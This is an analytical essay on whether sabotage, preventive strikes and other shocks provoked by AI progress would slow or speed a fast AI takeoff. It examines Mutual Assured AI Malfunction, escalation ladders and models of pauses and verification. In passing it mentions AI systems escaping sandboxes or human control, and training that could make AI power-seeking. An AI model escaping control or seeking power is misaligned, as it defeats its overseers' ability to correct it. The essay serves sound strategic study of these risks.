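# Whether shocks provoked by AI progress would slow or speed a fast AI takeoff

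## How a shock triggered by AI progress could feed back on that progress

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or a few years. The danger comes partly from what the AI systems might do and partly from how people might respond to them. A government that sees a rival pulling ahead could sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres or cut off their chip supply, and a developer in a hurry could cause a serious accident. Disruptive events like these, which AI progress makes more likely, are called capability-triggered shocks.

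Analysts disagree about whether a shock triggered by AI progress would slow or speed that progress, even when they agree that faster progress brings more shocks. Some think a shock would slow progress, leaving less to fear and less to go wrong, and so make further shocks less likely. Others think it would speed progress up, because governments would move AI development into secret, well-protected state projects, the race would intensify, or whichever side escaped the damage would end up further ahead.

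### Takeoff, compute and lead

AI research depends on ideas and on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models. As models improve, they do more of the work of finding and testing ideas. The end point is intelligence recursion, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as fully automated AI research, with AI systems building their successors. If that made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year.

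*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a fast takeoff in which compute doubles every six months and, by the end, AI makes research ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. The takeoff takes 18 months, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that distance takes about 15 months and the second half about three. These figures are assumptions for a scenario, not estimates, and the 18 months comes from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Still, progress speeds up because AI accelerates research, so the capabilities that outsiders have most reason to fear arrive close together at the end.

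A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, measured in months of progress. With a six-month lead, the follower is where the leader was six months ago, but it might need longer than six months to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's calibration, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. That flow shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted completely. On those numbers, sabotage that stopped the leader for a few months would shorten its lead without ending it.

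### Why faster progress may bring more shocks

War wastes lives and wealth, so for any war there should be some settlement that both sides would have preferred. The political scientist James Fearon gave a well-known account of why states fight anyway, and Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies it to a takeoff. The most important part is the commitment problem. Suppose one state is about to build a superweapon. Its neighbour might pay for a promise never to use it, and both would be better off than after a war. But nothing could make the first state keep its promise once it had the weapon, so the neighbour has a reason to attack before the weapon is built.

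In ordinary times, states keep many of their promises because they will have to deal with each other again. A state that breaks its word can expect sanctions, and one that starts a nuclear war can expect retaliation. A takeoff could remove these deterrents. An actor far enough ahead, especially one with technologies its rivals have never heard of, might take control of the whole world and leave nobody able to retaliate, so it would have no reason to hold back. A government that is behind can foresee this, and it may conclude that it has no better option than to start a war first. This argument applies even if the leading actor means no harm, as long as it cannot prove that it will do none later.

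An attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage is preventive, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an imminent assault. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that great powers fearing subjugation have sometimes launched preventive wars. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the same fear for deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance. States could also attack out of greed. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves as well as to deny them to others.

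Cotton-Barratt adds that speed makes mistakes more likely. States would have more information that their rivals lack, and leaders would have to judge weapons they barely understand, with no similar episode to learn from. Leaders might fail to find peaceful settlements in time even if they exist, which Cotton-Barratt thinks is the easier of the two problems to work on. Cotton-Barratt gives no firm figure for the risk, but notes that, for all anyone knows, a takeoff might be as likely to multiply the yearly risk of nuclear war by ten as to divide it by ten. The average of those two outcomes would be about five times today's risk.

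Fearon himself doubts that AI would undo nuclear deterrence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that a state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI. Such a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from all networks, and it could smuggle warheads past a missile defence. If he is right, the laggard has much less reason to strike first. I see no conflict between this view and Karl Mueller's point, in the same collection, that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. The fear that a rival is about to gain a disarming first strike could set off an attack even if no such strike is possible.

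Fearon describes how AI could affect the nuclear balance, while Mueller describes how frightened people might think it could. The risk of a preventive attack depends on what those people think.

A frightened rival also needs time to act. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judges in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a takeoff over months to years would probably give China time to notice an American lead and respond, unless a sudden breakthrough surprised it. A fast takeoff falls in that range, so a rival could see what was happening but could not count on having years to deal with it through diplomacy.

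Some shocks could happen without a hostile government. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences grow as systems become more capable. Misuse is also a danger. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese operators had used its coding tool to attack 30 companies and government agencies. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) describes this as the first known large cyber campaign with so little human involvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, raises similar concerns about new bioweapons and drone swarms.

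### Pace, yearly hazard and total shocks

The claim that a shock "makes things safer" could mean that it slows AI progress, lowers the hazard (the expected number of shocks per year at a given moment), or lowers the total (the number of shocks to expect before AI reaches a given capability). A slower takeoff has a lower hazard but lasts longer, so its total isn't necessarily lower.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hazard of a shock is 0.30 a year and proportional to the pace of progress, and that a capability threshold is two years away. The expected number of shocks before the threshold is then 0.30 × 2 = 0.6. Now suppose a shock occurs that multiplies the pace by *p* and the hazard at any given pace by *r*. If *r* is above 1, the same pace of progress carries a higher risk of further shocks than before, perhaps because rivals trust each other less.

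| | Hazard per year | Years to threshold | Further shocks expected on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 |
| After it, *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 1.2 | 0.18 | 4 | 0.72 |
| After it, *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 1.6 | 0.38 | 2.5 | 0.96 |

With *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 1.2, progress runs at half speed and the yearly hazard drops by 40%. This looks like damping over the next twelve months, but the threshold is now four years away instead of two, so the expected number of shocks before it rises from 0.6 to 0.72. With *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 1.6, both the yearly hazard and the expected number of shocks rise. If shocks strike independently, the chance of at least one further shock before the threshold is about 45% without the change, 51% in the first case and 62% in the second.

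The yearly hazard falls whenever *r* × *p* is below 1. The total hazard is 0.6 × *r* and does not depend on *p*, because halving the pace halves the yearly hazard but doubles the number of years. As long as hazard is proportional to pace, a shock therefore reduces the total only if it makes each step of progress less dangerous.

That conclusion depends on hazard being proportional to pace. If hazard rises with the square of pace, the total becomes 0.6 × *r* × *p*. Slowing then helps in the milder case, which gives 0.36 expected shocks instead of the original 0.6, but the harsher case still gives 0.77. If hazard does not depend on pace, each extra year adds exposure, and the total is 0.6 × *r* ÷ *p*, or 1.44 shocks in the milder case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) proves the general version for catastrophes that end civilisation. Without any policy response,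 faster technological progress raises cumulative risk if hazard grows more than proportionally with pace, lowers it if hazard grows less than proportionally, and leaves it unchanged if hazard grows proportionally. The same algebra applies to shocks that can happen more than once.

Which case fits a takeoff is an open question, and experts disagree along roughly these lines. Sarah Kreps, in the collection with Brundage, argues that the danger comes from a long run-up in which states cannot tell what their rivals have, so a faster and more visible race might be safer. This implies a hazard that builds up over time. Brundage thinks the speed itself is destabilising, which fits a hazard that rises steeply with pace. Accidents are probably a mixture. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) separates state risk, which builds up for every month that a model of a given capability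 exists, from step risk, which comes with each advance to a stronger model. Slower research adds months of state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

The simple formula omits one clear benefit of extra time, which is that people can use it to learn. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger of every later model to about 36% of what it would have been, so *r* in the illustration would fall during a delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes, so the size of this effect is a guess.

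It also matters whether the slowdown lasts. Cotton-Barratt thinks a persistent slowdown would help, though actions that would produce one are hard to find, and regards temporary pauses as more fraught because progress afterwards could be more explosive. In the illustration, if the shock halves the pace for only one year and progress then returns to full speed while *r* stays at 1.2, the total comes to 0.63 even if hazard rises with the square of pace. That is slightly worse than no shock. Full speed may also be faster than before, because compute can keep growing during a pause. It does in Gan's model, where a follower that needs 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start needs under six after two years. An attack that stopped research but left chip factories running would have a similar effect, and *p* could end up above 1.

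The count treats a stolen shipment of chips and a nuclear war as one shock each, so a lower total could still be a worse outcome. Using a single *p* for the whole frontier is also a simplification, because a strike usually hits one side. Damage to the follower might widen the leader's advantage without slowing the frontier, which gives the follower more to fear.

The values of *p* and *r* depend on how much progress a shock removes, for how long, and how the target reacts. A government that rebuilds underground and takes over its laboratories may recover much of the lost pace but alarm everyone else. The values also depend on whether rivals can still see what the target is doing, since they will assume the worst about progress they can't see. Leaders' choices matter too, because the same accident or act of sabotage can persuade one government to slow down and another to race.

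## The case that shocks slow the takeoff and reduce further danger

The most developed argument for damping, in which a shock lowers both the pace of progress and the risk of further shocks, is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and colleagues predict that to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into dominance, a powerful state will threaten the rival's project and, if threats fail, damage it. They expect the rival to foresee this and hold back, which would delay superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks).

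### Why rivals fear both success and failure

A state that starts an intelligence recursion with little human oversight may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the result. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, worry less about any particular weapon than about how fast such a state could invent and field new ones. If the state loses control, the AI systems could endanger everyone, including the state's allies.

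Rivals therefore can't take much comfort from news that the project is going well. Careful safety work makes a loss of control less likely, but it also makes the leader more likely to end up commanding an overwhelmingly powerful system. Rivals could worry less about both outcomes only if the project stalled or the leader shared control of it.

Chinese officials have already expressed milder versions of both fears. In September 2026 the political scientist Seva Gunitsky noted in *We're all going to die?* that China's state security minister had described American AI as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure. The country's internet regulator had also warned about advanced models escaping sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them. Neither warning was about sabotage, so they show concern but not an intention to attack.

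Leaders might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues. That would reduce the risk of preventive war, but it would also weaken MAIM, which works only if governments believe their rivals are alarmed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. This is a good reason to expect espionage but a weaker reason to expect an attack, which a head of government would usually have to approve.

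### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe steps a frightened government could take, in increasing order of severity. It could start by spying to learn what its rival is building and how far along the project is. It could then try covert sabotage, which sets the project back without revealing who did it. If that failed, it could launch an overt cyberattack, whose effects the victim would plainly see. Physical strikes on data centres are a last resort. Broader hostilities would go further still, with the state threatening targets unrelated to AI and moving up whatever military escalation ladder it already shares with its rival.

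The lower rungs of the escalation ladder give a frightened state options short of war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders' projects or stealing their best models. If they are right, the world may be safer when rivals can sabotage an AI project than when they can't.

They argue that sabotage is feasible for now. The largest data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily bury them. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise reports that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale. Only a developer at the top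 level could fend off a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

Some MAIM proposals are meant to stop states from escalating by mistake. Governments would tell each other in advance which activities would provoke them and how they would respond. They would put large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation.

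### How the loop closes

Suppose country A leads country B by six months and is about to hand its AI research over to AI systems. B's intelligence services find out, and B now sees a much greater threat than it did a month before. B warns A that it will disrupt the project, or carries out some sabotage. A either postpones the handover or spends time repairing the damage. Meanwhile B keeps working and learning from A's earlier advances, so the gap narrows. A is now further from a decisive advantage, and B has less reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the result to be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence and makes many loss-of-control scenarios less likely.

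In the earlier illustration, a slower project means *p* is below 1, but if hazard is proportional to pace, the total number of shocks falls only if *r*, the change in hazard at any given pace, is also below 1. The damping view therefore holds only if the narrower gap makes rivals less inclined to attack, or if they use the extra time to make AI less dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues give one reason to expect a lower *r*. They doubt the United States or China would normally go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state would be especially likely to take that risk if it could see that a rival's AI was in an intelligence explosion. A threat that kept anyone from starting a recursion would prevent the situation most likely to provoke an attack.

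The case that shocks slow the takeoff is stronger for threatened attacks than for actual ones. A threat can slow every leading project at once, works for as long as states believe it, and destroys nothing. An attack usually slows one project until its owner repairs the damage, and the owner may want revenge. But a threat is credible only if somebody is able and willing to carry it out.

### Pre-emption instead of retaliation

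Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model of the race to human-level AI, gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*

Here *I* is what the attacker loses by trying, *D* is the damage it suffers if the victim hits back, and *π* is the chance that the first strike destroys the victim's arsenal. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, an attacker with a 50% chance of success needs a prize worth 102. With a 10% chance, it needs a prize worth 910. A secure second-strike force makes *π* very small, so almost no prize is large enough.

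In the paper's AI race, the damage from a catastrophe doesn't affect a state's decision to go ahead, because a state that waits is just as exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rival. The paper concludes that the logic of nuclear deterrence fails here, because nobody can threaten a second strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja would agree that MAIM has no second strike, but they don't think it needs one. Under MAIM, rivals disable a dangerous project before it is finished, so a state that starts one loses it. This gives states a reason to wait that the model leaves out. MAIM also doesn't depend on attribution, the ability to work out who carried out an attack, because a government that expects somebody to wreck its project has a reason to hold back even if it will never learn who did it.

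This answers critics who say that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and attribution of nuclear deterrence, but a government that can't identify the saboteur may blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. Anonymous sabotage could therefore deter the project and still raise the risk of further shocks.

Other critics say that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion can serve as one, and that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. States can clarify a vague threat through continuing talks, and if talks fail, an early act of low-level sabotage can show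 that a state has crossed a line.

One critic argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster. Because progress in a fast takeoff is quickest at the end, a state that waited for unmistakable evidence could have very little time left. This favours early red lines, although governments will be least sure that a project is dangerous when it crosses them.

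### Why the threat could slow both sides

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish mutual deterrence from an ordinary race, in which each side tries to slow the other down while going as fast as it can. Under mutual deterrence, each side also holds back its own development because it expects sabotage if it goes too far. They call this a reciprocal slowdown.

They describe the choice with a simple game, in which higher numbers are better for the state making the decision.

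| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, on the usual view | 4 | 2 |
| Race, on the revised view | 3 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the usual view of an AI race overstates the rewards of racing. On that view, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both sides race and get a payoff of 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint. The two authors argue that a race raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well as the loser. A state that races alone may also fail to get far enough ahead to dominate, because rivals can steal its models, sabotage its projects or strike its data centres. If it relies on a recursion to pull away, it may lose control of the resulting AI.

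They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With their own payoffs, however, racing is still the safer choice. It gives the same result as restraint if the rival holds back and a better one if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival should still race. Deterrence would have to be stronger than they assume to change this. If the threat of sabotage cut the payoff from racing alone to 2, for example, restraint would be the better choice as long as the government thought the rival less than 50% likely to race. The 50% is only an illustration, since they intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, but the example shows that a stronger threat helps and that each side also needs some confidence in the other's restraint.

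That confidence depends on being able to see what the other side is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents admit. A model by Gan suggests that deterrence could work even with fairly poor observation. In the model, two countries agree to pause AI development, but either can cheat by advancing in secret. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if they race openly. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't stopped, but returns to the open race if it is caught in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

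In Gan's model, the punishment for cheating is a restarted race, but sabotage could make the punishment harsher. If an attack left the cheating country with a payoff of 0.6, the same as the model's payoff for a country that waits while its rival advances, a 27% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating.

This result depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and at the 32% threshold a country that cheated anyway would still get away with it about two times in three. The model also assumes that every report of cheating is true, but a false report could lead a state to sabotage a rival that had kept its promise, which would probably do more harm than restarting a race by mistake. Poor observation may therefore deter cheating without being reliable enough to justify an attack.

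### What sabotage does to a rival that won't stop

Some governments may go ahead despite the threat of sabotage. Analysts at RAND have argued that MAIM gives a determined rival little reason to stop, since halting a programme would leave it about as badly off as losing the programme to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can slow such a rival even if it doesn't stop it. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would take money and time away from AI research even if nobody ever attacked.

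If other states reserve their strongest threats for intelligence recursion, the rival also has a reason to choose research methods that keep humans more involved. This partly answers the RAND objection, because a state that gives up recursion can keep the rest of its AI programme. If the rival ignores every warning, refuses to negotiate and keeps hardening its project, other governments will at least know that it is determined to continue.

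Actual damage could also make a large lead harder to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that sabotage or a strike could halt work at a particular data centre almost at once. Stealing model weights can also narrow a lead, provided the thieves have the skill to use and improve the model. But theft doesn't slow the frontier, so it supports the damping view only if a smaller gap makes the follower less afraid.

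Critics of MAIM have warned that states might attack too early because of poor intelligence or a sudden breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this risk but say that any race to superintelligence would carry it. They argue that states would be tempted to attack each other's projects even without MAIM, and that clear warnings and agreed limits would make those attacks less chaotic.

They are right to compare the policy with an unmanaged race rather than with a peaceful world. But the policy could change how often states attack. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that international norms will become more accepting of sabotage against bids for superintelligence. A government that regards sabotage as legitimate self-defence may use it sooner, and against less threatening projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are more sympathetic to deterrence than most of its critics, say they can't determine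 whether deterrence or a race would carry the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

### Whether a smaller gap makes rivals feel safer

The last step of the loop assumes that rivals have less reason to attack when the gap between them is smaller. This is plausible if they fear the leader's existing advantage. But they may also fear a secret project, and Gan's model suggests that this fear becomes harder to manage as the gap shrinks.

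During a pause, each country needs enough time to discover a secret advance by the other and respond before it loses its position. In Gan's main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has up to 12 months to notice cheating. This window shrinks during the pause because both sides keep adding compute. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, and below about 6.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to the two countries.

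| Situation at the start of the pause | Time to respond at the start (months) | Cooperation lasts until month |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, relying mostly on the leader's ideas | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, doing more of its own research | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never possible |
| Equal rivals, where a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
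| Equal rivals, where a 6-month lead would be decisive | 6.0 | Never possible |

Rivals that are closer in compute have less time to respond and need more monitoring. Equal rivals can cooperate only if a decisive advantage requires a long lead. These results come from an assumed scenario about a formal pause, but a standoff based on sabotage would pose a similar problem. If sabotage cut a six-month lead to one month, the follower would have less to fear from the leader's current position, but the leader would have much more to fear from a secret project by the follower.

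A smaller gap could still reduce the hazard if each side can see what the other is doing, or if even a large lead in AI would not let one state dominate the other. Fearon argues that the second condition holds for states that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities. If neither condition holds, sabotage would still slow the leader, but it might not calm both sides.

### Using the time that deterrence buys

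Deterrence would probably slow AI progress without stopping it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and hardware would keep improving, because these improvements don't depend on a few enormous data centres. Developers would also get better at spreading training across many sites, and could eventually go beyond today's frontier without the large data centres that make easy targets. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary. They want it to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify.

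The delay would give researchers time to find better ways of controlling AI, and societies time to adapt. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states in a standoff may want AI systems that are good at outwitting and overpowering their adversaries, and that training systems for that purpose could make those systems more inclined to seek power. States would probably train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so it is hard to tell how much deterrence would add to the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether deterrence would raise or lower the overall risk from misaligned AI.

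Hendrycks and Khoja think the time would be best spent on verification, which they believe deterrence can lead to. Governments have little reason to let foreigners inspect their data centres when nothing forces them to. They are also unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. The threat of sabotage gives them a reason to negotiate and a way to enforce any agreement. States could begin by spying on each other, then add measures such as tracking chips and inspecting data centres with the help of AI. In the longer run, Hendrycks and colleagues envisage a slow recursion that several states supervise together.

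In Gan's model, how long cooperation lasts depends on verification and on how fast compute grows. In the main example, it lasts until month 18.9. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, it lasts until month 25.5, and if monitoring costs half as much, until month 31.8. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, it lasts only until month 10.9. One proposal from the AI Futures Project calls for a five-year pause, which is longer than cooperation lasts in any of these cases. A standoff that gave governments an extra year or two would be valuable mainly if they used it to make inspections cheaper and limit compute growth.

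### What happens if only missiles remain

The damping view depends heavily on the lower rungs of the ladder, covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that these might stop working. Governments would probably protect important AI projects much better than companies do now. Developers could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and AI could also improve surveillance against spies and insiders. Ballistic missile strikes might then be the only credible way to halt a project.

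Deterrence could become unstable even if only part of this happened. A state with weak cyber capabilities might lose its milder options while others kept theirs. A cyberattack might also succeed without doing enough damage to matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in recent wars between states with advanced cyber capabilities, very few cyberattacks have had a major effect.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a standoff based on missiles could go wrong. One state starts hiding its most advanced AI work, and its rival wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the most powerful system yet. To uphold deterrence, the rival considers firing missiles at the building, which could start a nuclear war. A similar problem would arise if the rival had judged the project correctly but the other government didn't believe AI was worth fighting over. MAIM works only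 if leaders on every side share roughly the same view of the danger, and the paper recalls a phrase from nuclear history, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word.

Rendall and colleagues' doubts about war between nuclear powers make this situation harder to manage. If a government doesn't believe that its rival would fire missiles because of a data centre, the threat won't slow its project, and the rival will have to accept the project or carry out the threat. Covert sabotage lets a state set a project back by months without facing that choice, and much of the case for damping depends on that option remaining available.

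## The case that attacks produce secret state projects and a harder race

If quiet sabotage fails or comes to light, the two governments are in an open confrontation, and critics of MAIM doubt that the victim would respond by slowing down. Together, they argue that the victim's government would decide that AI is a matter of national survival, take over or merge the private projects, hide them and spend more. Rivals could no longer judge how far the work had got and would assume the worst. Safety research and outside scrutiny would shrink under the pressure to win. Each attack would then make another attack more likely or the race more dangerous, which is the amplifying case.

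Most of these critics were arguing against MAIM as a policy, not predicting what would follow a particular strike. They give good reasons why a threat might fail to stop a determined government, but they say less about what that government would do next, so that part of the argument has weaker support.

### What an attack would teach the victim

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney argued that MAIM may never take hold, partly because many officials may not yet believe that AI could decide the balance of power. Governments currently treat AI training as normal and legitimate, and a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable. To act on MAIM's logic, leaders would need to be very confident that superintelligence was a decisive weapon.

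An attack could quickly change minds in the victim state. A government that risks war to damage a data centre shows how much it thinks the data centre matters, and officials who had dismissed superintelligence as science fiction would have to explain why a nuclear power took it so seriously. The victim's public would also be likely to see the attack as unprovoked, even though the attacker saw it as enforcing a limit, because most people regard AI training as legitimate.

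The victim might instead conclude that the technology is too dangerous for anyone to rush. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the very best outcomes involve an American government that is highly alert to AI, but that the very worst lie close to the same level of alertness. Domestic politics could also push either way. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents of a settlement to call it weakness and surrender to blackmail, while anti-war feeling could push a government to settle even when it shouldn't.

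None of this happens if the victim never learns it was attacked. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training. They would plausibly notice interference and could go back to the last good version. But a team that noticed a fault and blamed its own software would learn nothing about its rival's intentions. The amplifying view is therefore most convincing for overt attacks, while the damping view depends most on covert ones.

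### Why more sabotage might not stop the project

After an attack, the victim could still halt if it expected worse to follow, but Wildeford and Delaney think threats to sabotage AI are much less reliable than nuclear threats. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and ask whether MAIM has them.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Whether MAIM has it, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
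|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line | No. AI progress comes in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack |
| States can see an attack coming | No. Developers could hide or disperse their data centres, and outsiders struggle to judge what an AI system can do |
| The victim knows who attacked | No. Advanced AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Retaliatory forces survive a first strike | Unclear. Nobody knows what defences advanced AI could break |
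| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Unclear. Owners can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere |
| The weapons are very hard to lose control of | Unclear. Advanced AI systems might escape human control |
| Both sides understand all of this | Not yet |

Some of these rows matter less because MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. But MAIM still depends on sabotage working, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would work reliably.

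The RAND objection mentioned earlier is that a government might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails if halting would be about as bad for its state as being sabotaged (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*).

Suppose that, compared with halting, success would leave a state better off by an amount *G* and sabotage would leave it worse off by an amount *c*. If the project has a chance *q* of surviving sabotage, continuing is better on average when *q* × *G* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *c*, which means *q* must be above *c* ÷ (*G* + *c*). The RAND argument is that *c* is small. If *G* is 100 and *c* is 5, the project needs only about a 5% chance of surviving sabotage for continuing to be the better choice.

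Abecassis gives two reasons to think the problem is worse than that. First, *q* may be high, because sabotage probably delays a project without ending it. Even the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware is spread over many sites and varies between operators, and a company that spots an attack can switch off the power. It would also be hard to destroy enough of the hardware with missiles. Second, *G* may be enormous. A government that sees a choice between dominating the world and submitting to a rival will accept long delays and great expense.

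Someone who wanted to stop such a government would have to raise *c*. Abecassis describes this as a move from denial, which threatens to make the project fail, to punishment, which threatens to make the state regret the project even if it succeeds. Punishment could mean attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and these become more tempting when sabotage is weak. If it raised *c* to 200 in the example, the state would need a 67% chance of getting through, so the threat might work. But analysts generally consider credible denial more stable than punishment, and attacks on a country's wider economy or armed forces carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

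Halting is more attractive than the algebra suggests, for two reasons. First, Abecassis notes that leaders are often risk-averse, and a high chance of losing a huge investment could put them off even if the average return favoured going ahead. Second, *G* depends on what the rival does. Halting alone could mean submission, but if both sides halted, each would give up much less. If that cut *G* from 100 to 20, the break-even chance would rise from about 5% to 20%.

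Abecassis has also watched people play this out in exercises based on two scenarios, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides kept going at a reduced speed, and in the sessions Abecassis had seen, neither cyberattacks nor physical strikes ever halted AI development. Abecassis admits that the sample is small. The results are evidence against the hope that sabotage could stop a project, but they support only part of the amplifying case, since the players settled into a slower and fairly stable contest.

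A threat of attack could give a state a reason to hurry. Restating the RAND critique in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr points out that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could then prevent them from striking at all. This is one of the better arguments for a harder race, because it applies even to a government that wants only to be safe from the next attack. It assumes that superintelligence arrives as a recognisable breakthrough, which Mazarr doubts.

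In a later analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect that, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of the outcome that MAIM predicts. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and causes such a delay but the United States refuses to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but even someone who takes MAIM seriously can expect a 40% chance that the victim of such an attack would refuse to back down.

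### From private companies to a state project

Private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States. Delaney expects the government to take a more active role if China starts sabotaging their work. That could stop well short of a takeover, but much of the response would be beyond companies, which can't shoot down missiles, threaten retaliation or negotiate with Beijing. A government that took on those jobs would want a say in where the data centres were, who worked in them and what they published.

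Attacks on the Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programmes can't settle whether governments would take over private AI research after an attack, because both programmes already belonged to the state. The claim that they would rests on reasoning about what governments would need, with no close precedent.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a possible uncooperative American strategy. The United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any MAIM attack and harden its AI projects. It would also deliberately make it hard for an enemy to tell how advanced the projects were, where to strike, and how Washington might respond. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but they say it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory and isn't obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines and escalation.

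They offer this as an option for a government that nobody has attacked yet, and it would look much more attractive to one that had just lost a data centre. Delaney's essay for IAPS sets out the policies that would suit each side. People who prefer MAIM should want data centres in remote places, with security kept below the highest level so that rivals can watch them and disrupt them without missiles. People who prefer an American race should want hardened sites, training spread over many locations and a credible promise of severe retaliation. After an attack, a president would probably struggle to justify leaving the country's AI laboratories easy to break into.

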